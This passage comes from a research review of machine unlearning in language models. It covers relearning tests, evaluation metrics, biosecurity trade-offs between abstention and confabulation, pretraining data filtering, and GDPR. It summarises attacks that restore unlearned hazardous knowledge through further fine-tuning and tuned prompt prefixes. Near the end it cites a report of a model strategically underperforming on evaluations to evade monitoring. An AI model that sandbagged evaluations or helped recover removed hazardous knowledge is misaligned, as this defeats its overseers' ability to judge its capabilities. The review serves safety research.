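Further training has restored much of the knowledge that unlearning supposedly removed. In Deeb and Roger's tests on facts that models had learned in pretraining, it recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions had four options and guessing would score about 25%. For example, a model that scored 65% originally and 57% after recovery would have regained 88% of its accuracy but only 80% of its advantage over guessing.

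One of the methods in those tests trained the model on wrong answers, so it taught the model to confabulate, much as MEOW does. Most of the true answers remained in the model.

Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts taught by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on randomly generated names and birth years, and an early version of their paper wrongly stated that these facts were recoverable too. A reviewer's question led them to discover that some names appeared more than once with different years. With unique names, recovery fell below 35% after gradient ascent with a retain loss and after training on wrong answers. This is close to guessing, since a model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same further training. Recovery remained high after RMU. The first two methods seem to have removed most of the random facts but left facts from pretraining largely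 in place.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo, but they tested only one set of facts taught by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) supports their suspicion in models that take images as input. Unlearning made these models lose invented faces and landmarks much sooner than real ones. Repetition may also matter, since *Behemoth* (2026) cites work in which facts that appeared more often in the training data were harder to unlearn.

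Kaleem, Yang and Yeung, and Goel and colleagues all taught their models the facts shortly before unlearning them. If such facts are easier to remove, the traces they found probably understate how much knowledge from pretraining remains after unlearning. This doesn't hold for every number they report. For example, the size of the over-suppression may depend on how strongly the model had memorized a one-word answer.

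Relearning tests can also overstate how much knowledge remains. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a model that predates the TOFU benchmark and fine-tuned it on questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. The model then did better on questions about other TOFU authors, whom it had never encountered, because the benchmark's answers share patterns. Someone running the same test on an unlearned model could mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge. Kaleem's random cities and never-taught comparison guard against this error.

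Results may not carry over from one dataset to another. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones. The unlearned models relearned the forgotten class less readily than the retrained models on handwritten digits, but more readily on faces.

The evidence is also limited by model size. Kaleem's models have fewer than a billion parameters and Yang and Yeung's main ones fewer than two billion, because each comparison requires training several reference models. The studies by Goel and colleagues and by Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues use models of up to 9 and 14 billion parameters, but they measure whether a model recognizes a subject, not whether it retains a particular answer. Reference models that were never taught the material are rare for knowledge acquired in pretraining, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) includes one. That model, which had never trained on the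 filtered-out material, needed 350 steps of further training to match an unfiltered model, while a model unlearned with RMU did so within 50.

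## What each kind of test can distinguish

Probes and relearning tests can detect knowledge left in a model, but they don't show what the model tells a user. Most unlearning papers use easier tests that measure the model's answers. Each of these tests distinguishes some outcomes but not others, so two studies can both report success when one model abstains and the other makes things up.

### Multiple-choice accuracy

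A score of 25% on WMDP's four-option questions has several possible explanations. The model may not know the answers. It may be so damaged that it picks the same letter every time, which is right about a quarter of the time if the right answers are spread evenly across the letters. It may have lost only the ability to answer in this format. Or it may know the answers but choose at random whenever a question looks hazardous.

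A score near 25% also doesn't rule out some knowledge. On about 1,270 biology questions, luck can move a guesser's score by roughly 2.4 points in either direction. A model that scored 27.4% could therefore be guessing on every question, or know about 40 of the answers and guess the rest.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the model's answer. They can compare the four answer letters, compare the length-adjusted probabilities of the four answer texts, or let the model write freely and check what it writes. Feng and colleagues found that this choice can reverse the conclusion. Under a published attack that puts specially chosen text in front of each question, the unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions when judged by letters, so much of its knowledge seemed to have survived. It scored 26.3% when judged by what it wrote. Writing an answer is harder than choosing a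 letter, so the lower score doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone, but it does show that a high letter score may not translate into usable answers.

Another experiment measured how much added text Zephyr-7B needed to answer correctly before and after unlearning. When the right letter only had to be more likely than the other three, RMU and NPO made a small difference. When it had to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, both methods lowered the success rate considerably. A broken answer format would produce this pattern, because a stray symbol can be more likely than every letter, and comparing only the four letters would not reveal it. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate and NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

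### Tests that may teach the model

Feng and colleagues also worry that a test can supply the knowledge it is supposed to detect, as fine-tuning did in their TOFU experiment. They argue that prompts can have a similar effect. They trained a small Llama model until it overfitted to WMDP's biology questions, searched for text that raised this model's score, and added the same text before the questions when testing the ordinary Llama. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had never undergone unlearning and so had no unlearned knowledge to recover.

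They support this with a calculation. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits},$$

while recording the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits. The prompt is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers.

But this is only an upper limit. The attack's text was tuned on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have encoded hundreds of other answers. In the Llama experiment, the added text may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had. The evidence makes a rise in accuracy under attack ambiguous, but it doesn't show that such attacks generally teach the model.

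Some recoveries are much harder to explain as new learning. Feng and colleagues cite a model that scored 64.4% on the biology questions before RMU, 29.9% after it, and 62.4% after further training on a handful of examples from the retain set. A few harmless examples could hardly have taught the model about 400 answers, so it had probably kept them.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much information a test could have added and give results for several answer formats. They also suggest using memorization tests as a one-sided check. If a model still reproduces a memorized passage, unlearning has failed, but if it doesn't, unlearning may or may not have worked.

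### Overlap with the true answer

The version of ROUGE that TOFU uses finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the reply and the true answer, then divides its length by the length of the true answer. Take "Maren Oskeld was born in Tromsø, Norway", which has seven words:

| Reply | Shared words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Maren Oskeld was born in Aarhus, Denmark." | 5 | 0.71 |
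| "I don't have any information about where she was born." | 2 | 0.29 |
| "Maren born born born born" | 2 | 0.29 |
| "Tromsø." | 1 | 0.14 |

Only the last reply reveals the fact, but it has the lowest overlap, so it looks like the most successful forgetting. The refusal and the noise have the same overlap. The confabulation looks like the worst failure because it repeats the sentence structure.

If the reference answer is just "Tromsø", the last reply scores 1 and the others score 0. The leak is now obvious, but the confabulation, the refusal and the noise count as equal successes. Reference answers vary in length between benchmarks, so the same overlap score can mean different things on each.

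### Checking the measures themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 measures of knowledge. They trained 30 small Llama models on data that included a tenth of TOFU's author profiles, in varied formats, and another 30 on similar data without those profiles. A good measure should give the first group higher scores, and the researchers used AUROC to summarize how well each measure separated the groups. ROUGE scored 0.79, the truth ratio 0.95, and extraction strength 0.92. Extraction strength depends on how much of the true answer a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word.

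They also tested whether each measure gave stable results. They compressed some unlearned models by storing the weights less precisely and retrained others on the forget set. A measure lost points if compression made forgotten knowledge seem to return, or if an unlearned model's score recovered faster than a retrained model's. Extraction strength did best overall.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, objected that this rule penalized a measure only for moving towards knowledge. Compression can damage a model's writing, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows. If $m$ is the score before compression and $m'$ the score after, they propose

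$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}.$$

If ROUGE falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the old rule gives full marks and the new one gives 0.67. They changed the relearning rule in the same way and repeated the evaluation with 20 measures and 150 unlearned models. These are the overall scores, which combine accuracy and stability:

| Measure | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.88 |
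| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Logit lens | not tested | 0.90 |
| Activation patching | not tested | 0.95 |

The truth ratio and ROUGE did worse almost entirely on relearning rather than compression, so the example of damaged writing doesn't explain most of the change.

Activation patching, the measure that Lee and colleagues introduce, tests whether the original model can still read the answer from another model's activations. They run the original model on a question and its true answer, but replace the activations at one layer with those of a retrained model. The log-probability of the answer falls by some amount $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$. They repeat this with the unlearned model's activations and call the new fall $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$. The layer's score is

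$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_{\text{ret}}}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1}.$$

If the retrained model's activations lower the answer's log-probability by 4 nats and the unlearned model's lower it by only 1, the score is 0.25, and most of the knowledge is still readable at that layer. The final score is an average over layers, with more weight on those where the retrained model's activations make a bigger difference. As a check, Lee and colleagues scored small Llama models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set, and got 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00.

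The measure can't detect over-suppression because its score is capped at 1, so a fall of 10 nats would score the same as a fall of 4. It also requires a retrained model. If unlearning left the answer in a form the original model couldn't decode, the measure would count it as erased.

Both evaluations compare models that learned the facts with models that didn't, so neither checks whether a measure can separate abstention, noise and confabulation. If the 30 untaught models confabulated as often as Yuan and colleagues' reference model did, the truth ratio's AUROC of 0.95 mainly shows that it separates knowledge from confabulation. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same two criteria to measures for models that take images as well as text.

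Very little remaining knowledge can also be a warning sign. On Dorna and colleagues' combined scale, where a higher score means less knowledge remains, a retrained model scored 0.31 and gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.97, which they describe as forgetting too aggressively.

### Judging by another model

A second language model can judge what kind of answer each reply is, which word overlap cannot do. But its judgment depends on the labels it can choose from, and none of the following four studies used labels that cover refusal, fabrication, leakage and gibberish together. Yuan and colleagues had their judge look only for fabrications, and Tan and colleagues had theirs look only for fabrications and leaks. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez gave theirs no label for false statements. Liu and colleagues gave theirs no label for gibberish, so it counted many nonsensical replies as abstentions.

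Little evidence shows how often the judges are wrong. Guang and colleagues compared their AI judges with human raters by average score, so the comparison doesn't identify the replies a judge misread. Gu and colleagues checked their phrase-matching program against a language model's labels, which doesn't show how accurate those labels are.

Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, report error rates for a smaller kind of labeller, a program that estimates whether a reply supports a given statement. They compared it with one person's labels for 381 replies, 257 of which that person judged to fully endorse a disinformation narrative. The program found 75.5% of these, and 74.0% of the replies it flagged were flagged correctly.

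That is less impressive than it sounds, because flagging every reply would have been correct 67% of the time. The program wrongly flagged 68 of the 124 replies that it should have left unflagged. It mostly had trouble distinguishing endorsement from mention. When the researchers counted both as positive, 95.4% of flagged replies were correct. All 381 replies came from models before unlearning, so these rates may not hold for the clipped or garbled text that unlearning can produce.

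### Between suppression and collapse

Makovska and Fletcher studied two narratives rather than single facts. The first is that NATO expansion forced Russia into its war against Ukraine, and the second is that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. They applied gradient ascent, two versions of gradient ascent that use retained data, and NPO to four models of about 12 billion parameters, saving a copy of the model every ten training steps.

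Early copies often still repeated the narrative. Late copies could avoid it mainly because their output was empty, repetitive or broken. The useful copies came in between, and the researchers devised a score to find them. Suppose $B$ replies repeated the narrative before unlearning, $A$ usable replies still do afterwards, and $D$ of $N$ replies are now broken. When $B$ is above zero, the score is

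$$\text{SCE} = \frac{\max(B-A,\,0)}{B}\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)^2.$$

If repetitions drop from 40 to 10 across 50 replies, and five replies are broken, the score is $0.75 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.61$. A model that produces only noise scores zero. This corrects a serious fault in accuracy and word overlap, which don't penalize noise.

The formula has no term for truth, so a model that replaced the narrative with a different falsehood in every reply would score 1. Makovska and Fletcher regard refusal as a failure but report it separately from the score. They also found that some unlearned models argued against the narrative they had previously repeated, and they caution that suppressing a narrative is not the same as teaching the truth.

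On factual questions, confabulation may be worst at the middle stage. Tan and colleagues' method, for example, produced many fabrications at every strength they tried below the one at which the model barely answered. A score that rewards fluent replies without the target fact would favour those weaker settings.

The score can also miss damage elsewhere. One selected model scored a perfect 1.000, but its perplexity on retained answers was about 220, so it was on average as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 220 equally likely ones. Another scored lower, at 0.982, but had a perplexity of only 1.7.

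The researchers' full set of tests, LENS, consists of direct questions about each narrative, questions that attribute it to commentators, and questions that set it beside a competing explanation. The unlearning used only direct questions, but its effect often carried over to the other two forms. At the selected stage, the models repeated the Taiwan narrative 77% less often on direct questions, 68% less often when the question attributed it to others, and 58% less often in comparisons.

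Another test replaced the countries' names with letters and checked whether the model restored the names. For the NATO narrative, the model did so in none of 27,720 replies before unlearning and in 43 afterwards. This was rare, but the model evidently still associated the abstract story with the real countries.

### Why results on entropy seem to conflict

Entropy could help separate a guess from a remembered fact, since a model that doesn't know an answer might spread its probability more widely. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured next-token entropy at the point where a reply states the fact. It averaged 1.42 for 50 facts the model had memorized and 3.96 for 50 invented ones. In natural logarithms, these correspond to even choices among about 4 and 52 tokens. The paper also found that existing unlearning methods raise entropy there.

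Zare Zade and colleagues seem to report the opposite. Gradient ascent with a retain loss had a "token entropy" of 92% when the model had to forget two of TOFU's authors, but only 0.8% when it had to forget ten. However, their measure describes the variety of words in the finished reply, not the model's uncertainty about the next one. If $f_i$ is the share of the reply taken up by the $i$-th distinct word and $n$ is the reply's length, it is

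$$\frac{-\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i}{\log_2 n}.$$

"Maren born born born born" scores 0.31. The invented birthplace in Aarhus and the admission of ignorance both score 1 because neither repeats a word. A string of different random words would also score 1. The measure therefore detects repetitive noise, but it can't distinguish between confabulation, abstention and noise that doesn't repeat.

The two kinds of entropy can move in opposite directions. Entropy maximization is designed to raise next-token entropy, yet it scored only 14% to 44% on Zare Zade and colleagues' measure. A model can give tokens nearly equal probabilities at each step and still print the same one repeatedly if that token is always slightly more probable than the others.

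Gu and colleagues' result is a more direct conflict, because they did measure next-token probabilities and found that gradient-ascent models concentrated them on a few odd tokens. But they looked at the first token of the reply, whereas Xu, Qu and colleagues looked at the token that states the fact. This difference matters because, after one reinforcement-learning method, entropy rose by 0.405 at fact-bearing tokens but only 0.093 at ordinary ones. Fact-bearing tokens made up less than a tenth of the replies, so an average over whole replies would mostly reflect the ordinary tokens.

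The studies also measured gradient ascent at different stages. In Xu, Qu and colleagues' comparison, it lowered overlap with the true answers only from 76.9 to 68.4, so the model had forgotten little. Most of Gu and colleagues' gradient-ascent models had lost nearly all their general knowledge. The change is visible within Zare Zade and colleagues' study. They made five passes through the forget set in each test, or about 6 updates for two authors and 31 for ten, and word variety collapsed between the two-author test and the ten-author test. Differences in the tokens and quantities measured and in the amount of training can therefore explain the disagreement, but this explanation is untested because none of the three studies follows both kinds of entropy through the same training run.

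Even at the right token, high entropy is weak evidence of successful unlearning. Xu, Qu and colleagues use it as a proxy for ignorance, but Kaleem's models that were never taught the facts were probably confident in wrong answers. Xu, Qu and colleagues also train the model to have high entropy at tokens that carry facts, so a high value afterwards shows that this training worked but doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

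### The tests compared

In the table, "gap" means that no study discussed here has checked the test against known cases of that outcome. "Not measured" means that the test doesn't examine the outcome.

| Test | Abstention | Noise | Confabulation | Recoverable trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Not measured unless "I don't know" is an option | Can look like ignorance | Can look like ignorance | Shows only knowledge that affects the chosen letter |
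| Word overlap (ROUGE) | Usually low | Usually low | Low or high, depending on shared wording | Separates taught from untaught models moderately well; misses short leaks |
| Refusal phrases and follow-up questions | Counts refusals and whether they hold | Merged with other non-refusals | Merged with other non-refusals | Not measured |
| Language-model judge | Can label it; error rate is a gap | Sometimes mistaken for abstention | Can label it; error rate is a gap | Detects only facts stated in the reply |
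| LENS | Reported separately from the main score | Lowers the main score | Gap | Tests narratives in new forms; gap for single facts |
| Forget quality | Gap | Can pass by accident | Often resembles the retrained model | Can miss facts repeated word for word |
| Entropy at the fact-bearing token | Gap | Gap | Higher for invented facts in one small comparison | Gap |
| Word variety in the reply | High, like confabulation | Low if repetitive | High, like abstention | Not measured |
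| Linear probes and logit lens | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Detect known suppression; can miss knowledge that returns quickly |
| Activation patching | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Separates taught from untaught models well; misses over-suppression |
| Relearning speed | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Detects known suppression; may teach the model |
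| Probability of the right answer, compared with an untaught model | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Shows over-suppression, but general damage can contribute |

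## Which outcome is safer for biosecurity

None of these tests measures harm. An unlearned model's answer to a question about hazardous biology affects someone who wants to cause harm, a researcher with a legitimate reason to ask, and an evaluator deciding whether the model is safe to release in different ways. No study discussed here has given people models that abstain, produce noise or confabulate and then compared how much they accomplished. Any comparison of the three outcomes therefore rests on arguments, analogies from computer security and experiments with proxy questions.

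### Whether a false answer would hinder a misuser

If unlearning has removed the knowledge, a misuser won't get the right answer however the model responds. If the model abstains or outputs noise, the misuser can tell that it can't help and look elsewhere at once. A misuser who believes a confabulated answer may first waste time and materials on it.

*HoneyTrap* (2026) proposes a defence for chatbots based on this idea. When the system classifies a request as malicious, it responds slowly and gives misleading answers to waste the attacker's time and computing power. It directly answers requests it classifies as harmless.

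*Perry* (2025), a framework for testing deception in network defence, provides some evidence that decoys work. An attacker run by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with them. This is weak evidence because there were so few successes. If decoys made no difference, both successes would still fall in the ten trials without decoys about 6% of the time. A more convincing result is that about 90% of the attacker's commands went to decoys.

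Neither system involved biology. *HoneyTrap* misleads only people whose requests it judges malicious, but confabulation after unlearning comes from the model's weights, so a terrorist, a vaccine researcher and a student could all get the same invented answer. A developer could add a classifier to pick out malicious requests, but the system could then refuse them instead of giving false answers.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a search tool can find hazardous information, a misuser could use the tool without the model. The misuser could also use it to check the model's answers. False answers would therefore waste the most effort when the information is hard to find elsewhere, but a partly correct answer would also be most valuable in that case.

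Partly correct answers are a realistic concern. When Yuan, Pang and colleagues used NPO to make a model unlearn TOFU authors, more than a quarter of its answers still implied the correct answer. A convincing falsehood about a technical subject probably also has to include a good deal of accurate material.

False laboratory advice could cause an accident that hurts the person following it and people nearby, whatever that person intended. There are no tests in the sources discussed here of how often such accidents would happen, or of how much of a malicious user's effort false answers about biology would waste.

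### Training on false documents about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether false documents make hazardous knowledge harder to restore. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text after filtering out documents about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. They reasoned that if missing knowledge is hard to restore, replacing it with false beliefs might make restoring it even harder. Researchers at Anthropic had reported early success with this approach. Models they trained on incorrect information about hazardous topics almost always repeated it, even under jailbreaks.

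O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set in two ways. One version made changes that a non-expert was not meant to notice. The other altered the text radically and kept referring to high-school cell biology. They then mixed the false documents into the final stage of pretraining.

The researchers found no convincing benefit from combining false documents with filtering, compared with filtering alone. The false documents slightly slowed relearning as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the documents were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores on the biology questions than to lower them.

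False documents shouldn't be able to teach a model true facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better, and that rewriting each document separately did not produce a coherent set of false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues had more success implanting mostly one claim at a time, with many documents supporting the same background story. The poor result may therefore reflect how the documents were written, though a consistent false account of a whole scientific field would be much harder to write than one about a narrow topic like baking cakes.

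The experiment is evidence against using false documents to protect a model. It does not show whether the documents would waste a misuser's effort, because the researchers measured scores on proxy questions and did not study how people used the answers.

### What a legitimate researcher loses

A researcher who receives a refusal or gibberish at least knows to consult another source, but one who receives a fluent falsehood could use it to design an experiment.

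Unlearning can also spoil answers to harmless questions. Ko and colleagues call these losses "knowledge holes". A question counts as a hole if it is valid, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the answer. They report a 98.7% failure rate for RMU on questions that a second language model wrote while searching for failures.

That model earned the highest reward when a valid question drew gibberish. The researchers kept only the questions that earned this reward, then narrowed them down:

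| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Earned the highest reward during the search | 1,627 |
| Left after removing invalid questions and those the forget set could help answer | 359 |
| Left after thinning out similar questions | 75 |

The unlearned model's replies to 74 of the final 75 questions (98.7%) got the lowest grade. The final set included only questions that had already drawn gibberish during the search, so the figure mainly shows that the failures were repeatable. The failures were still real losses, because the original model's replies to the same questions averaged 7.7 out of 10 and none got the lowest grade.

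The 45.7% failure rate on the 105 questions written without such a search is a better guide to ordinary use, though it applies only to topics close to the hazardous material. It may also understate the problem for biologists. The researchers started with 1,000 questions and dropped most of them, probably because the biology papers in the forget set contain a lot of ordinary science that could help answer them. Biologists would also ask questions like the dropped ones, and RMU had trained directly on those papers.

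The damage barely showed on standard benchmarks. The model's MMLU score fell by about a point, as in Gu and colleagues' tests, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.26 to 6.96 out of 10.

Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the holes, using a different model that had unlearned general harmful content through a variant of gradient ascent. Further training on the failed questions improved the answers but raised the share of harmful replies from zero to 10% with one training objective and to 90% with another. They then added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning on the original model. Over three rounds, the share of neighbouring questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. A new search after each round found new holes.

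### Developers' positions on partial and misleading answers

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models' behavior that allow a model to withhold information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best the model can do. A model that declines all or part of a task should be open about not helping, but it doesn't have to explain why. Anthropic calls such a model a "transparent conscientious objector". Models should also tell people what they can't help with so that users can look elsewhere.

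Anthropic does not want its models to give real help towards biological weapons, even to someone who is probably working on vaccines, because it considers the risk of helping an attacker too high. A model may therefore refuse to answer a genuine vaccine researcher's question, but it should not give a false answer instead.

Anthropic's rules are a better fit for a model that knows the answer and chooses what to say than for one with altered knowledge. Under those rules, a model should assert only what it believes to be true. If developers trained a model to believe a false claim, it could meet that condition and still mislead everyone who asked. Anthropic also says its models should basically never actively deceive the people they interact with, and deliberately training a model to believe false biology is hard to reconcile with the purpose of that rule.

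OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids its models from ever helping anyone create biological weapons. For questions that fall short of that, the company has moved away from choosing between full compliance and outright refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this choice suits biology badly, because a model can often answer safely in general terms when a detailed answer would be dangerous. OpenAI illustrates the difficulty with a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a celebration or building explosives.

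Safe completion trains the model to be as helpful as it can while keeping the answer itself safe, instead of classifying the user's intent. OpenAI used it for GPT-5 and compared the model with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. It found that GPT-5 was safer, especially on dual-use questions, that its failures were less severe, and that its answers were much more helpful. A partial answer of this kind can be entirely true, because it leaves out details without replacing them with false ones.

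Safe completion depends on the model having sound general knowledge of the subject, and RMU damaged that knowledge in Ko and colleagues' tests. None of these sources reports a test of safe completion on a model with unlearned biology, so we don't know whether the model's general answers would be accurate, incoherent or invented.

### What an evaluator can conclude

An evaluator may see a wrong answer because the model lacks the knowledge, because unlearning has suppressed it, or because the model is deliberately underperforming. Deliberate underperformance is no longer a remote possibility, since OpenAI reports in its GPT-6 Astra system card that when it pushed the model to evade monitoring, the model could strategically underperform on evaluations without being detected. A model that confabulates because of unlearning gives an evaluator the same kind of evidence, a plausible wrong answer,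 even if it has no strategy.

Abstention and noise are easier to recognise, but either can hide intact knowledge, as the refusals of Chen and colleagues' control models did.

Multiple-choice scores can mislead evaluators in the other direction, by making an ignorant model look knowledgeable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option on WMDP's biology questions scores 46%, far above chance. They gave three large language models only the answer options, without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The table shows how their own models scored on those questions and on the rest:

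| Training data | All questions (%) | The 405 guessable questions (%) | The other 868 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Weaker filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |
| Stronger filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |

A score near 40% on the full set can therefore come from a model that learned little of the hazardous material. When the researchers removed the options from the prompt and scored the four answers separately by their probability, the filtered models performed at about chance. They also checked whether filtering had merely left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. Extra practice raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the model with the weaker filter by about two points each, so unfamiliarity did not explain the gap.

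A lower score does not necessarily mean that less knowledge remains. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its activations on hazardous text point at right angles to the original ones. Circuit breaking produced lower multiple-choice scores than filtering but was less durable. It quickly lost its effect after further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, while the filtered models' scores on biology didn't improve.

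Resistance to many kinds of tampering suggests that a model lacks a capability, which its answers alone cannot show. O'Brien and colleagues therefore see such resistance as useful evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.

### Models behind an interface and downloadable models

How much this resistance matters depends on how people get access to the model. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, users can only send it prompts. The developer can screen those prompts and the replies, watch for misuse and correct mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers that screen prompts to stop many attacks but not all. According to the web summary of EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only when people use a model through interfaces that its developer monitors.

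Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Making a model abstain or give false answers protects little if the knowledge remains and further training can remove that behavior. Some people may restore access to the knowledge by accident. Companies often train downloaded models on their own documents, and the Wikipedia experiment suggests that such harmless training can undo circuit breaking.

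In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep hazardous knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms associated with hazardous biology. The stronger filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weaker filter used a small language model to check flagged documents in the final training stage and restore harmless ones. Even with this check, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

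The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and they cover only proxies for dangerous knowledge.

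Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt or that a search tool finds. The filtered models answered biology questions well when given the relevant research summary. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences held up in every test. This weakness could be useful when a model is behind an interface, because O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could let only verified researchers connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge.

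By the time O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025, some frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data. According to the paper, none had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, or how they measured success.

Later work has made filtering more resistant to further training that restores the filtered-out knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates ordinary pretraining on filtered data with gradient ascent on the unwanted knowledge. Compared with filtering alone, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Larger models gave a better trade-off between this resistance and performance on retained text. The test targeted medical knowledge in general, so a developer who used the method this broadly would also remove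 a great deal that is useful to legitimate researchers.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to models trained on protein sequences. It varies model size and filter strictness, then measures the computing power needed to restore the lost ability. These models don't answer questions in sentences, so the style of a refusal is irrelevant and the main concern is how easily the lost ability can be restored. The paper cites work by Rathi and Radford on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models.

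*Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* show how hard it is to restore knowledge, but not how a model answers questions without it. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold conversations. If Kalai and colleagues are right about why models guess, a filtered model could still make up answers about biology it was never trained on. Its developer would also have to train it to abstain. "I don't know" would then usually be true, and someone who trained the refusals away would recover little hazardous knowledge. Neither study tested a filtered model that had been trained to abstain.

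## Which outcome is safer for privacy

A false answer about a person can harm someone who never used the model, whereas a false answer in biosecurity mainly affects the person who receives it and those nearby. Suppose Maren Oskeld asks a company to make its model forget that she was once treated for an illness. The model stops revealing the illness but now tells people, falsely, that she was convicted of fraud. She may never find out, because the model tells other people in private conversations. There is also no document she could ask a publisher to take down, and the false story may change from one conversation to the next.

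Unlearning has produced false claims of this kind. For example, Peleg, Singh and colleagues' model gave false abuse allegations when asked about a pop singer.

### What the law requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, given what it uses the data for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, and the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) uses the same wording for this right.

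Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased, whether or not the data are accurate, but only on certain grounds. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 17 GDPR Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* reproduces the British text, in which one ground is that the company no longer needs the data for their original purpose. Another is that the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for using the data.

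A model that replaces Oskeld's true birthplace with an invented one might therefore satisfy Article 17 and breach Article 5(1)(d) in the same sentence. Correction is an awkward remedy for her because, as Yuan and colleagues pointed out, she would have to supply the fact she wanted removed. Article 5(1)(d) also allows a company to erase inaccurate data instead of correcting them. The closest equivalent to erasure in a model's answers is to stop naming any birthplace for her.

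### What European authorities have said about models

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, whether a trained model contains personal data. The authorities had no common position at the time. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this depends on the model. Personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though these look nothing like the original records.

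The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, provided that the operation involves no other personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into its training, the likelihood of someone extracting that data directly from the model is insignificant, as is the likelihood of someone obtaining it by asking questions, deliberately or by accident. Authorities should consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including direct access to the model, and take account of cost, time and available technology.

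A model that abstains when asked about Oskeld but states her birthplace after a little further training would be hard to call anonymous under the EDPB's test, especially if anyone can download it. But removing one person's data would rarely make a model anonymous, because the test covers everyone in the training data. The test concerns whether a model is anonymous, not whether a company has complied with a single erasure request. Still, it suggests that an authority might judge a remaining trace by how easily someone could get the data out.

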